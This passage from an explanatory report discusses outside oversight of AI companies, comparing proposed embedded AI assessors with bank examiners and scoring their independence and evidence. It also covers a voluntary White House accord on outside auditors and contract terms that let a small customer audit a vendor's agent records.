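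Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank supervision, compared the proposed embedded assessors with the examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, whereas the AI assessors can only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), she said the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department if the AI company chooses its assessors, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions. Hill also admitted that bank examiners had failed to prevent major collapses and had often faced criticism for being too close to the banks.

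On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, these assessors would score at most 2 for control, because the companies invited them and no law guarantees their access. Refusing payment would not raise Transluce's score, although an assessor that needs no fee has less to lose by publishing bad news. The evidence would often score only 1, because much of it comes from logs that the companies control.

Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

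An assessor inside Anthropic or OpenAI will not normally check whether one customer's agent logged all its emails, but a small customer can use terms similar to Transluce's. The moving company's contract could let its auditor ask the vendor for any record of the agent's work and tell the company's directors which requests the vendor refused.
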